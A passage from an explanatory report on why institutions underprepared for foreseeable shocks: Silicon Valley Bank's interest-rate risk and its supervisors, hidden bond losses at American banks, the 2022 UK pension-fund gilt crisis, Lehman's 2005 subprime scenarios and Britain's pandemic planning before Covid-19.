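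The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, repeated the message in October 2013, when its *Managing Sensitivity to Market Risk in a Challenging Interest Rate Environment* (2013) asked banks to prepare for rising rates. The agency thought that securities at a number of banks could lose a material amount relative to capital, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FDIC Advises Banks On Managing Interest Rate Risk* (2013). The next year, the FDIC's *Effective Governance Processes for Managing Interest Rate Risk* (2014) reminded directors that they had final responsibility and needed a basic understanding of the risk, though they did not have to master the modelling. The FDIC wrote its 2013 letter for the banks it supervised, which did not include Silicon Valley Bank, but the Federal Reserve had joined in issuing the 2010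 advisory.

The 2010 advisory mainly asked banks to measure their risk, which takes little effort even when rates take twelve years to rise. Silicon Valley Bank still was not doing this properly in April 2022, when it gave supervisors a self-assessment against the advisory. The gaps it reported included too few scenarios, poor data and late reports. The supervisors recorded no concerns and did not change the bank's ratings or their own plans.

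### What the supervisors did

Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, noticed its weak control of interest-rate risk in the regular examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022 and criticized it in written advice or spoken remarks. A formal finding would have obliged the bank to fix the problem, but examiners issued the first one on interest-rate risk only in November 2022, after the bank's income forecasts had proved wrong. The bank kept a satisfactory rating for this risk throughout those years, which made a closer look seem less urgent. A single examiner covered interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, sometimes along with other subjects, in two to three weeks.

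The staff's priorities also depended on whether they thought low or rising interest rates were the greater danger. A Federal Reserve risk report for 2021 concentrated on the dangers of low rates and did not list interest-rate risk among its top risks. By June 2022 this had changed. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a special report from that month that listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. Silicon Valley Bank was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller. But the supervisory team postponed a full examination of the bank's interest-rate risk until 2023 to deal with governance and cash management first. On 14 February 2023 staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on how rising rates were harming some banks, using Silicon Valley Bank as an example. The proposed next steps included staff training and articles for the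 industry.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, which would have committed the bank to correcting how it managed several risks, but they never delivered it. Staff interviewed for the review described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Seeking agreement between San Francisco and Washington before changing a rating also took time.

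More findings of the same kind might not have helped. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) criticised supervisors for failing to prioritise the findings or focus them on the financial risks that sank the bank. In testimony to the Senate, Kupiec (2023) pointed out that the losses were visible in the bank's quarterly reports. The inspector general's staff concluded from interviews that the supervisory team had looked closely at committees, policies and processes but paid less attention to the bank's deteriorating finances. The draft of the planned memorandum likewise listed the programmes for information technology, outside suppliers, internal audit and cash management, but did not single out interest-rate risk.

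Supervisors also had weaker rules than before 2019, when the Federal Reserve relaxed its requirements for banks of this size. The old rules would have required the bank to hold more cash and easily sold securities, and in December 2022 it would have been about 9 percent short of the requirement. The bank would also have had to subtract losses on securities available for sale from its regulatory capital, the equity that counts towards its legal minimum. This would have lowered its capital by $1.9 billion, but the much larger loss on held-to-maturity securities would still not have counted. The old rules would therefore probably have forced the bank to act on its cash shortage, but its capital would still have looked much healthier than it was.

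### Two trillion dollars of losses

Other banks had made the same kind of investment. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the market value of American banks' assets fell by an average of 10 percent between early 2022 and early 2023, or about $2 trillion in total. An earlier version of the study put the total at $2.2 trillion, close to the whole equity of the banking system, according to the NBER summary *The Fed's Monetary Tightening and the Risk Levels of US Banks*. Market prices were not available for every loan, so the study applied the price changes of traded bond and property indexes to each bank's reported holdings. The estimate for any one bank is therefore rough.

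Granja and colleagues, a team that includes the same researchers, checked the total another way. They found 62 listed banks that had published the duration of all their assets, after allowing for hedges. The average duration was 4.6, so a two-point rise in yields would have reduced the value of those assets by 9.2 percent. The same percentage loss on the banking system's $24 trillion of assets again comes to about $2 trillion, assuming that banks that did not publish a figure resembled those that did.

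Banks had hedged only about 6 percent of the system's assets with interest-rate swaps, contracts in which a bank typically pays a fixed rate and receives one that rises with the market. More than three quarters of the banks in the largest sample reported no significant use of swaps at the end of 2021. The banks that would have benefited most from hedging, those with fragile funding or large exposures, hedged no more than others before rates rose, and some cut their hedges during the rise.

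Most of these banks survived. Jiang and colleagues estimated that 186 banks could have become insolvent if half of their uninsured depositors had withdrawn. Together, the 186 banks had about $300 billion of assets, roughly 1.4 times as much as Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had at the end of 2022. But the number of failures in 2023 is a poor test of the estimate, because the government intervened. It guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to banks for up to a year against the face value of their safe bonds, instead of the lower market value.

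### Why banks neither sold nor hedged

Accounting rules let banks keep the losses out of their reported equity. Banks must record bonds classified as "available for sale" at market value, but they can record bonds classified as "held to maturity" at roughly what they paid. During 2021 and 2022 banks moved almost $1 trillion of securities into the second category, and by the end of 2022 it contained 45 percent of their securities. Granja and colleagues estimate that the transfers kept $175 billion of losses out of reported equity.

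The rule makes some sense if a bank can wait until a safe bond matures, because it will get all its money back and a temporary fall in price need not force it to raise capital or cut lending. But the bank will earn the old low rate for years while the market pays more, and the present value of the difference equals the loss it would record by selling. The rule also depends on the bank being able to wait, which is hardest for the banks with the most reason to hide losses. More than 10 percent of banks that relied on uninsured deposits for over half their funding reclassified securities, compared with 1 percent of those that relied on them for less than a fifth.

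Fuster and colleagues looked at what large banks did with individual bonds. The banks cut their purchases from about 20 percent of the portfolio per quarter in 2021 to 3 or 4 percent for most of 2022 and 2023, and bought bonds with shorter durations. But they sold unusually few. In 2022 and 2023 they were three to four times more likely to sell a bond worth what the accounts showed than one worth less, and eight to nine times more likely to sell one worth more. This aversion to selling at a loss was about twice as strong at banks whose regulatory capital left out unrealised losses, where selling a bond at a loss would reduce that capital.

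A bank that used the held-to-maturity category to hide a loss made it even harder to stop the loss from growing, because the category discourages selling the bonds or hedging them, the easiest ways to do so. If a bank sells some of these bonds, it generally has to record the rest at market value too, so selling one bond can expose the losses on thousands. The bonds also cannot qualify for hedge accounting, which lets a bank report the gain on a hedge alongside the loss it offsets. Without hedge accounting, a sensible hedge can make reported profits swing.

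Starting to hedge was also costly. About half of the large banks in the study had no hedges that qualified for hedge accounting, and most banks that had none in one quarter still had none in the next. Mortgage bonds were especially hard to hedge because their duration keeps changing. Among available-for-sale securities, banks hedged 61 percent of the interest-rate exposure on Treasury bonds but only 11 percent on mortgage bonds. Granja and colleagues doubt that the hedge accounting rules held most banks back. The two findings are compatible if the rules limited banks that already hedged, while many others never started hedging.

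The two teams also differ over motive. Granja and colleagues suggest that some weak banks may have been gambling, because shareholders would gain if rates fell, while the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss if rates rose enough to destroy the bank. Fuster and colleagues think that large banks mostly wanted less risk, since they were buying shorter bonds, but found it expensive to get rid of the risk they already had. Fuster's team also found that banks had put their riskiest mortgage bonds in the held-to-maturity category even before rates rose, which suggests that someone at those banks understood the risk. Accounting costs cannot explain why Silicon Valley Bank's managers removed hedges they already had. The managers were betting on lower rates, whether or not they saw it that way. Their bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder returns, with hardly any reduction for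 poor risk management.

### Whether deposits protect a bank

The economists Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl had argued before the crisis that banks are much less exposed to interest rates than their bonds suggest. When market rates rise, banks raise the rates they pay depositors by much less, because many customers value convenience or do not bother to move their money. Cheap deposits therefore become more valuable to the bank, which offsets some of the fall in the value of its bonds. They found that banks' interest margins had stayed steady through large swings in rates. If they are right, counting only the losses on assets exaggerates the damage from rising rates.

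In the simplest case, deposits fully offset the loss on a bond. Suppose a bank used a $100 deposit to buy the $100 bond that lost $8.53 when rates rose from 2 to 3 percent, and the deposit pays no interest and stays for ten years. Compared with borrowing at market rates, the deposit now saves the bank $3 a year, up from $2. That extra dollar a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today, exactly what the bond lost. But if the depositor leaves tomorrow, the bank has to sell the bond to repay the $100, and the bond is worth only $91.47.

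Uninsured depositors have a reason to leave if they think others will. Suppose a bank owes depositors $90, of which $60 is uninsured, and its bonds are now worth $85. Its low-interest deposits are worth another $12 to it as long as everyone stays, so the bank is worth $97 and can cover what it owes. If the uninsured depositors withdraw, it sells $60 of bonds to pay them and has $25 left. The remaining deposits are worth only a third of the $12, or $4, so the bank has $29 to set against the $30 it still owes. Because the run makes a solvent bank insolvent, an uninsured depositor who expects one has reason to withdraw early. Jiang and colleagues base their account of the danger on this mechanism. They find that such a bank can pay everyone when rates are low, and that a ruinous run becomes possible only once bond losses are large.

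Silicon Valley Bank's protection had started to weaken well before the run. During 2022, start-ups spent their cash, and customers moved money from accounts that paid nothing to accounts that paid interest. Mortgage bonds were a further problem for any bank that held them, because their duration grew as rates rose, and there was no reason to expect deposits to last correspondingly longer. Fuster and colleagues found that banks with more mortgage bonds suffered larger falls in the market value of their equity, even after counting the rest of the balance sheet.

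Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl accepted the point about runs. In a paper with Olivier Wang after the failure, they argued that deposits are a hedge only while depositors stay, and that uninsured depositors have more reason to run as rates rise. They advised banks to choose their bonds as if depositors would demand more interest than usual, which means holding shorter-term bonds. Silicon Valley Bank's managers had done the reverse in April 2022 by assuming that deposits would stay longer.

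## Stress tests milder than the shock: British pension funds and American mortgages

In September 2022 British pension funds nearly set off a collapse in the market for British government bonds, although regulators and fund managers had tested how a sudden rise in interest rates would affect the funds. In 2005 analysts at the American investment bank Lehman Brothers calculated quite accurately how much investors in risky mortgages would lose if house prices fell. Unlike the managers of Silicon Valley Bank, both groups had run a reasonable stress test, a calculation of what a specified bad scenario would do to an institution or investment. But the British tests covered only smaller rises in interest rates than the one that occurred, and Lehman's analysts gave the scenario that came true only a 5% chance.

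### Why pension funds borrow to buy bonds

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement. When long-term interest rates fall, the scheme needs more money today to pay the same pensions later. Liability-driven investment, or LDI, means choosing investments whose value rises and falls with the cost of those promises. Long-dated gilts, which are British government bonds, do this best, especially those whose payments rise with inflation.

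Many schemes have too little money to match their promises with gilts alone, and want to keep some of it in shares in the hope that higher returns will close the gap. In a letter to Parliament on 5 October, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability wrote that more than 40 percent of schemes had been in deficit in August 2021 (Cunliffe, 2022). A scheme that borrows can hold enough gilts and still own shares. At the end of 2021, LDI strategies held about £1.4 trillion of assets.

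Suppose a pension scheme has made promises worth £400 million today and has £350 million in assets. It keeps £250 million in shares and other investments and puts £100 million into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £200 million against its gilts and holds £300 million of gilts with a duration of 20, so a rise of one percentage point in yields cuts their value by about 20 percent. The promises have the same duration, and the scheme's other investments keep their value.

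| £ million | Before | Yields up 1 point | Yields up 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilts held by the fund | 300 | 240 | 204 |
| Fund's debt | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Fund's capital | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Gilts to sell to restore 3:1 | 0 | 120 | 192 |
| Scheme's deficit | 50 | 30 | 18 |

The fund survives a rise in yields of 1 percentage point, but a rise of 1.6 points nearly wipes it out. The pension scheme as a whole gains from higher yields, because the pensions it has promised lose more value than its investments do. But a smaller deficit doesn't provide the cash or extra security that the fund's lenders want within days.

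The fund survives a rise of 1 percentage point in yields, but it then holds £6 of gilts for every £1 of its own capital, up from £3. To get back to £3, it has to sell half of its remaining gilts or ask the scheme for another £40 million.

If a fund holds gilts worth L times its capital, with a duration of D years, a rise in yields of about 1/(L × D) wipes out its capital. With L = 3 and D = 20, that is 1/60, or about 1.67 percentage points. The true figure would be a little higher, because the duration rule overstates the losses from large rises in yields.

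### What the Bank of England tested in 2018

In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined borrowing by financial firms other than banks. It assessed whether the pension schemes that used the most derivatives (here, contracts whose value depends on interest rates) could meet the cash calls on them if rates suddenly rose by up to 1 percentage point. The committee concluded that someone needed to monitor borrowing by liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, and the next year the Bank helped the Pensions Regulator survey schemes. The Bank did not regulate the schemes, the LDI managers or the funds, and most of the funds were legally based abroad.

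A jump of 1 point was severe by past standards. In data going back to 2000, the yield on 30-year gilts had never risen by more than 0.29 points in a day. Other tests and the industry's own risk management also covered rises of at most 1 point over such a short period, and LDI funds typically held enough capital to absorb a rise of about that size.

The 2018 exercise had other gaps that a harsher rise in rates would not have closed. Wilkins, who was on the committee when she wrote her account, notes that it left out pooled funds, in which many schemes invest together, and assumed that affected firms could adjust in time. Pooled funds managed only about 15 percent of LDI money, but they had the most trouble in 2022 because their managers had to collect cash from large numbers of small schemes. The Bank had also tested cash calls on derivatives, but the larger problem in 2022 was calls on loans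 secured on gilts.

In 2017 the clothing retailer Next told the Bank's agents, who gather information from businesses, that higher interest rates might leave LDI funds short of cash and force them to sell assets. Cunliffe (2022) confirmed this in a second letter to Parliament, dated 18 October, adding that Next's representative had thought the risk relatively low.

### From 22 to 28 September

On Thursday 22 September the Bank raised its interest rate to 2.25 percent and announced that it would start selling gilts. Investors had expected both steps, and long-term yields rose by about 0.2 percentage points. On Friday the Chancellor announced a "Growth Plan" that included tax cuts. Investors doubted that the government was committed to controlling its finances, long-term yields rose by another 0.3 points, and LDI managers told the Bank for the first time that they were worried.

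On Monday the 30-year yield rose by about half a percentage point. The managers warned that they might have to sell large quantities of long-dated gilts. Taken at face value, their warnings implied sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday morning yields fell by 0.2 points and a more orderly sale seemed possible, but by evening yields had climbed by 0.67 points. Several managers told the Bank that at those yields many funds would owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to the funds would then have taken over the gilts and probably sold them.

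Bank staff worked overnight on a rescue. Late on Wednesday morning, 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. Cunliffe puts the earlier rise in yields over those few days at 1.6 percentage points, while Wilkins puts it at 1.3. Both figures are larger than the rise the industry had tested for.

The Bank initially offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day until 14 October. In the first six auctions it bought only £3.7 billion, partly because investors trusted the offer and had less reason to sell quickly. But the offer did not cover inflation-linked gilts, which the Bank had never bought in its monetary policy operations and had no system for buying. On 10 October heavy selling pushed the 30-year inflation-linked yield up by about 0.6 points in a day, and the next morning the Bank started buying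 those gilts too. In total it bought £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of inflation-linked ones, and it had sold them all by 12 January 2023.

The rescue itself benefited from preparation. After a market panic at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020, the Bank and others had worked on ways for central banks to calm a market in trouble. Wilkins attributes part of the operation's success to that work, experienced staff and good information from the market.

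### How forced sales feed on themselves

When an LDI fund sells gilts to repay its debts, it pushes their price down. This reduces the capital of every other fund that holds similar gilts, so those funds have to sell as well. Pension and LDI funds were the largest holders of long-dated inflation-linked gilts, so the natural buyers were all trying to sell at once. Between 23 and 28 September they faced calls for an estimated £66 billion of cash and collateral. In the first few days they managed to sell less than £5 billion of gilts, and even that helped drive yields up at record speed.

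A little algebra shows how this enlarges a shock. Suppose bad news raises yields by s points, and every point of increase makes funds sell enough gilts to raise yields by another k points. The first round of sales adds ks, the sales prompted by that rise add k²s, and so on. If k is below one, the total is:

s + ks + k²s + … = s/(1 − k)

A manager who tests a fund on the assumption that other funds do not react has set k to zero and counts only the initial shock, s. If k is actually 0.4, a 1-point shock grows to 1.67 points, just enough to wipe out the fund in the example. If k is one or more, the sum has no limit, and yields keep rising until an outsider such as a central bank intervenes.

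Research at the Bank, which Wilkins cites, attributes nearly half of the fall in gilt prices to forced sales by LDI funds. In this simple model, k is the share of the total rise in yields caused by forced sales, so k would have been almost 0.5. The news alone would have raised yields by very roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points, less than the 1-point rise that the industry had tested. This estimate is crude, because sales push prices down further as buyers disappear. But it suggests that many funds could have withstood the initial shock if other funds had not been selling.

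No fund could have calculated this alone, because it would have needed to know what the others owned, how much they had borrowed and when they would sell. A regulator can ask all the funds for that information. Dutch pension funds faced similar difficulties in 2022 without disrupting the wider market. They had borrowed less, held a wider mix of bonds and faced a smaller rise in yields, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

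### The stricter standard

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2022), the Financial Policy Committee concluded that the funds' buffers had been too low and less usable than expected. It wanted LDI funds to be able to withstand severe but plausible market moves, including those of that autumn. In the meantime, it asked regulators to make the funds keep the extra protection they had built up since the crisis.

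In March 2023 the committee recommended that the Pensions Regulator set a permanent minimum as soon as possible, and judged that funds should withstand a rise in yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, a fund whose gilts have a duration of 20 can hold at most £2 of gilts for each pound of capital. To keep its gilts, the scheme in the example would have to move £50 million from its other investments into the LDI fund. More capital also weakens the spiral, because funds can absorb a larger fall in gilt prices before they have to sell. Cunliffe warned, however, that they would probably start selling before their capital ran out.

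In 2024 the Bank was also running a system-wide exploratory scenario to study the spiral directly. It examined how banks and other financial firms would behave in a market shock and how their reactions might combine to make it worse. This fills the main gap in the 2018 exercise, but the accuracy of the results still depends on whether firms can predict what they would do in a panic, including whether they would keep lending to one another.

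### Lehman Brothers' five scenarios

The American mortgage crisis began with subprime loans, which lenders made mostly to people with poor credit records. Investment banks bundled these loans into securities and divided each bundle into tranches. Losses fell first on the lowest-rated tranches and reached the highest-rated ones only after wiping out the others. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reviewed what analysts at five large banks wrote about these securities between 2004 and 2006, referring to the banks only as A to E. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) identified Lehman Brothers as the source of the most striking report, dated 15 August 2005.

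Lehman's analysts estimated what share of a typical pool of new subprime loans investors would lose under each of five paths for house prices.

| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
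| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years house prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008 the market prices of comparable securities implied losses of 17 to 22 percent, and in 2012 the forecast was about 22 percent. The analysts had therefore estimated the effect of falling prices well, though slightly too low.

The analysts had given the meltdown scenario a low probability. Gerardi and colleagues say that the analysts spent no time discussing its consequences, even though the analysts' own tables implied widespread defaults among highly rated securities. Foote and colleagues are a little more generous, saying that the analysts pointed out massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches in the same report. Weighting the losses in the five scenarios by their probabilities gives an average of 6.0 percent, barely more than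 the base case. An investor who looked only at that average would hardly have noticed the meltdown scenario, which could wipe out many of the lower-rated tranches.

Lehman had written off $8.2 billion on mortgages by June 2008 and went bankrupt that September. The analysts wrote their report for investors, so it does not show what the bank's own risk managers believed.

### Estimating losses without a crash in the data

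Almost all subprime loans were made after 1998, and house prices had only risen since then, so analysts had no national fall to learn from. They could still compare places where prices had risen quickly with places where they had hardly moved. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88 percent since borrowers took out their loans, 2 percent of the loans were in arrears, compared with 20 percent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6 percent. Analysts at one bank fitted a curve to such figures in 2006. Extending it to a 20 percent fall in prices would have predicted arrears of 35 percent; the actual figure two years later was 39 percent.

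Gerardi and colleagues checked whether this was luck. They fitted a statistical model to Massachusetts homes bought in 2000–2004, when prices there rose by more than 10 percent a year, and then ran it with the price changes that followed. The model accounted for about 85 percent of the foreclosures among subprime borrowers who had bought in 2004, and 63 percent among those who had bought in 2005. These were underestimates, but anyone who had run the model with falling prices would have seen that foreclosures would rise.

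In June 2005, one bank would not project mortgage losses for house price falls of more than 2.5 percent a year, because its data contained no meaningful declines. Later that year, another bank's worst case was house price growth of 0 to 5 percent. In December, the first bank tested falls of 30 percent on the coasts and 10 percent inland.

It took that scenario from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which had tested a much harsher fall in house prices than Lehman had. The agency predicted losses of 5.8 percent on 2005 subprime loans, less than half of what the bank's analysts calculated for the same scenario, and expected no investment-grade security to be downgraded. The test was falsely reassuring, despite its harsh scenario, because the agency's model badly underestimated the effect of falling house prices.

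### Was one in twenty unreasonable?

The crash alone does not prove Lehman's analysts wrong, because an event with a 5 percent chance will sometimes happen. Economists still disagreed in 2005 about whether houses were overpriced. Analysts at another bank noted that national prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, that regional falls had come with deep recessions, and that few economists expected a recession soon. Analysts at a rival bank replied that inflation-adjusted prices had often fallen.

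The table's other rows are harder to defend. Lehman's analysts assigned an 80 percent chance to house prices rising by 5 percent a year or more. Even the base case was optimistic given the historical record. Foote and colleagues point out that American house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year, after inflation, between 1890 and 2004.

But even an investor who accepted the 5 percent figure had reason to pay up to a twentieth of the possible loss to avoid it. In a comment published with the 2009 study, the economist Deborah Lucas suggested that many investors knowingly risked large losses because they had too little incentive to avoid them. Foote and colleagues doubt that bad incentives explain much, since executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into its mortgage funds and Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of their company. This is evidence that they believed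 in the investments, though people also knowingly take large risks with their own money.

Britain's regulators and fund managers used past data to set the severity of the worst scenario they considered. Lehman's analysts went beyond their data to imagine falling prices, but seem to have concluded from the same short history that the scenario hardly mattered. These errors need different remedies. A fund manager can first use the formula to calculate that a rise of 1.67 points would exhaust the fund's capital, and only then ask how such a rise might happen. An investor who already has an alarming figure like Lehman's 17.1 percent needs to decide what to do about it, and a more precise forecast may add little.

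### Whether firms can prepare for every extreme

Cunliffe and the Bank of England both conceded that it might not be reasonable to expect investors to insure against the most extreme outcomes. If LDI funds had to withstand a sudden rise in yields of 5 percentage points, a fund with a duration of 20 could not borrow at all. The pension schemes invested in it would have to give up either some of their protection against falling rates or their shares, which they hoped would close their deficits. Similarly, a mortgage lender that had to survive any fall in house prices could lend only to buyers with very large deposits.

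This is a good argument against holding capital for every extreme, but a weak one against calculating the effects, since that takes little effort. Foote and colleagues recommend asking whether a financial firm could survive a 20 percent fall in house prices even when such a fall seems remote. They compare house-price crashes to earthquakes, which nobody can predict but builders can prepare for. The San Francisco earthquake of 1989 killed about 60 people, while one of similar strength in Haiti in 2010 killed 200,000. They attribute the difference to building codes. The two cases also differed in other ways, including how close the earthquake was to the city, but strict codes clearly help.

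Some preparation also costs much less than holding more capital. After the Bank's purchases gave them time, pension schemes sold other assets and drew on their cash to provide LDI funds with an estimated £33 billion. Many had the money before then but could not move it within a few days. They could have agreed beforehand which assets to sell, who would approve the sale and how to get the cash to the fund.

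The defence is weakest when other people bear part of the loss. In the days after the Growth Plan, British lenders withdrew around 40 percent of their mortgage offers because they could no longer price them, and the Treasury had to promise to cover any losses on the Bank's purchases. An LDI fund has little reason to consider either effect when deciding how much capital to hold, so a regulator can sensibly require more than the fund would choose.

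## Covid-19: plans for a different disease, and growth that people misjudged

Before 2020, British officials had rehearsed for a hypothetical pandemic that would kill up to 400,000 people, more than Covid-19 had killed in Britain by the middle of 2023. Their scenario was severe enough, unlike the one used to test the pension funds. But the hypothetical virus was influenza, the exercise began after it had spread through the country, and officials never finished acting on most of the lessons. When a different virus arrived, many people also misjudged how quickly it would spread.

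### Exercises and warnings

Heather Hallett's *Module 1* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic in October 2016. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand quickly enough.

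The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar series of exercises, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought a new influenza virus to Chicago, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths. In a draft report that October, officials described confusion over who was in charge, too little money for the response, and a domestic industry that could not make enough masks and other supplies.

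In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not ready. The next month, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners simulated a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus in a one-day exercise called Event 201.

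Coronaviruses had already caused two dangerous new diseases. SARS killed 774 people in 2002–2003, and MERS, first identified in 2012, killed about a third of known patients. By 2018 the WHO had put both on its list of diseases that urgently needed research, along with "Disease X", its name for a dangerous infection that nobody had discovered. Several British officials and departments nevertheless told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a black swan. Hallett rejected this because a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

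### The countries that ranked highest

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. By the end of 2020, each had lost about 1,100 people per million to Covid-19, one of the higher rates in the world.

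The compilers had concluded that no country, including these two, was fully prepared, and the average score was 40.2. Most of their questions were about what a country had, such as laws, laboratories and published plans. These questions could not measure whether its leaders would use these resources in time. The United States ranked 175th for access to health care, which was easy to miss in its overall score.

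Researchers disagree about whether the index predicted anything. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and uncounted deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States remained an exception. The adjustment matters because rich countries tend to have high scores, old populations and good records of deaths. The index may therefore have measured something useful, but ranking first was not evidence that a country was safe.

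### Plans for influenza

British planners based their preparations on a "reasonable worst case" for each danger. In 2019 the worst case was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 for any other new infectious disease. Officials had based the smaller figure on experience with SARS, although their scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate how likely or harmful a new disease would be. By June 2023 Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, a little over a quarter of the influenza figure but more than 1,100 times the figure for other new diseases.

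Officials had a separate system for each of the two worst cases. For rare and dangerous diseases such as Ebola, health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts, but only in small numbers. England's special treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. For influenza, officials expected to treat the sick and manage the deaths. Their 2011 strategy, still in force in 2020, assumed that they could not stop a new virus from spreading, and they planned to encourage healthy people to carry on as normal. Nobody had planned to test, trace or quarantine people on a national scale.

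The assumption made more sense for influenza, because one person typically infects the next within about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate contacts. The early form of Covid-19 took about five days, so tracing had a better chance. But Covid-19 was harder to control than SARS, because many people spread it before they felt ill.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that planning for the wrong disease was a smaller mistake than planning to cope with a disaster instead of preventing it. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but his criticism has merit. The 2011 strategy aimed to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, so even an influenza pandemic that followed the plan would have been a catastrophe.

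Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, replied that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff could not have handled many pandemic scenarios. That is a fair reason not to write a separate plan for every virus. But mass testing, contact tracing and spare hospital beds are useful against many diseases, and planners can invest in them without guessing which disease will come. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, made much the same argument for general capabilities. Health officials had believed that their influenza plans already provided these capabilities, a belief people described as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government virtually abandoned the influenza strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

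### Lessons left unfinished

In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the threat of pandemic influenza and asked for more work on it, including on "more radical measures" to slow a virus. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month, but left those measures out of its work plan. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. It drafted an emergency law and completed some of its work on managing deaths, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

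Preparations for leaving the European Union cannot explain all of this, since the board had already missed its deadline. They also helped in some ways. Ministers told the Inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could later move to pandemic work, and had learned more about the supply of medicines. But the unit responsible for every kind of emergency was too small to prepare for two at once. The board also gave false comfort to Hancock, who said he had found its existence reassuring.

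Officials had come closer to rehearsing the right disease in February 2016. In Exercise Alice, they imagined 50 MERS patients in England with about 650 contacts, and discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on the South Korean outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health assigned none of the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing or completed the comparison. The department had also paused separate research on quarantine in East Asia to save staff time.

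Participants in a SARS exercise in June 2003 had already drawn these lessons about contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. Hallett blames the lack of progress partly on staff turnover, a habit of setting up processes instead of solving problems, and secrecy. The association representing English councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation had taken legal action, and did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. In response to Hallett's second report, the UK government promised to track its commitments on a dashboard. This should make unfinished work easier to notice, although the officials responsible for Cygnus also had a table of lessons that still needed action.

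### The after-effects of swine flu in 2009

The 2009 influenza pandemic weakened preparations for the next one in two ways. In Britain it killed 457 people by the official count, and much of the country's vaccine and protective equipment went unused. Hallett thinks this gave governments a false sense of security. In the United States, hospitals and states used up much of the national stockpile of masks. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Risk Management*, cite a report by former advisers to President Obama, who found that Congress had not provided enough money to refill the stockpile.

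In March 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that a severe year-long pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks, and that it had about 1 percent of that. Hospitals had only small reserves of their own. As Chen and colleagues explain, many manufacturers and suppliers of medical goods had adopted just-in-time delivery, in which goods arrive shortly before they are needed. This saves money in ordinary years but leaves almost nothing in reserve when everyone orders at once.

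Britain had larger stocks but struggled to distribute them. The health department's most senior official told the Inquiry that protective equipment never ran out nationally, though staff in some places had too little or had to use the wrong kind.

### How much experience of SARS and MERS explains

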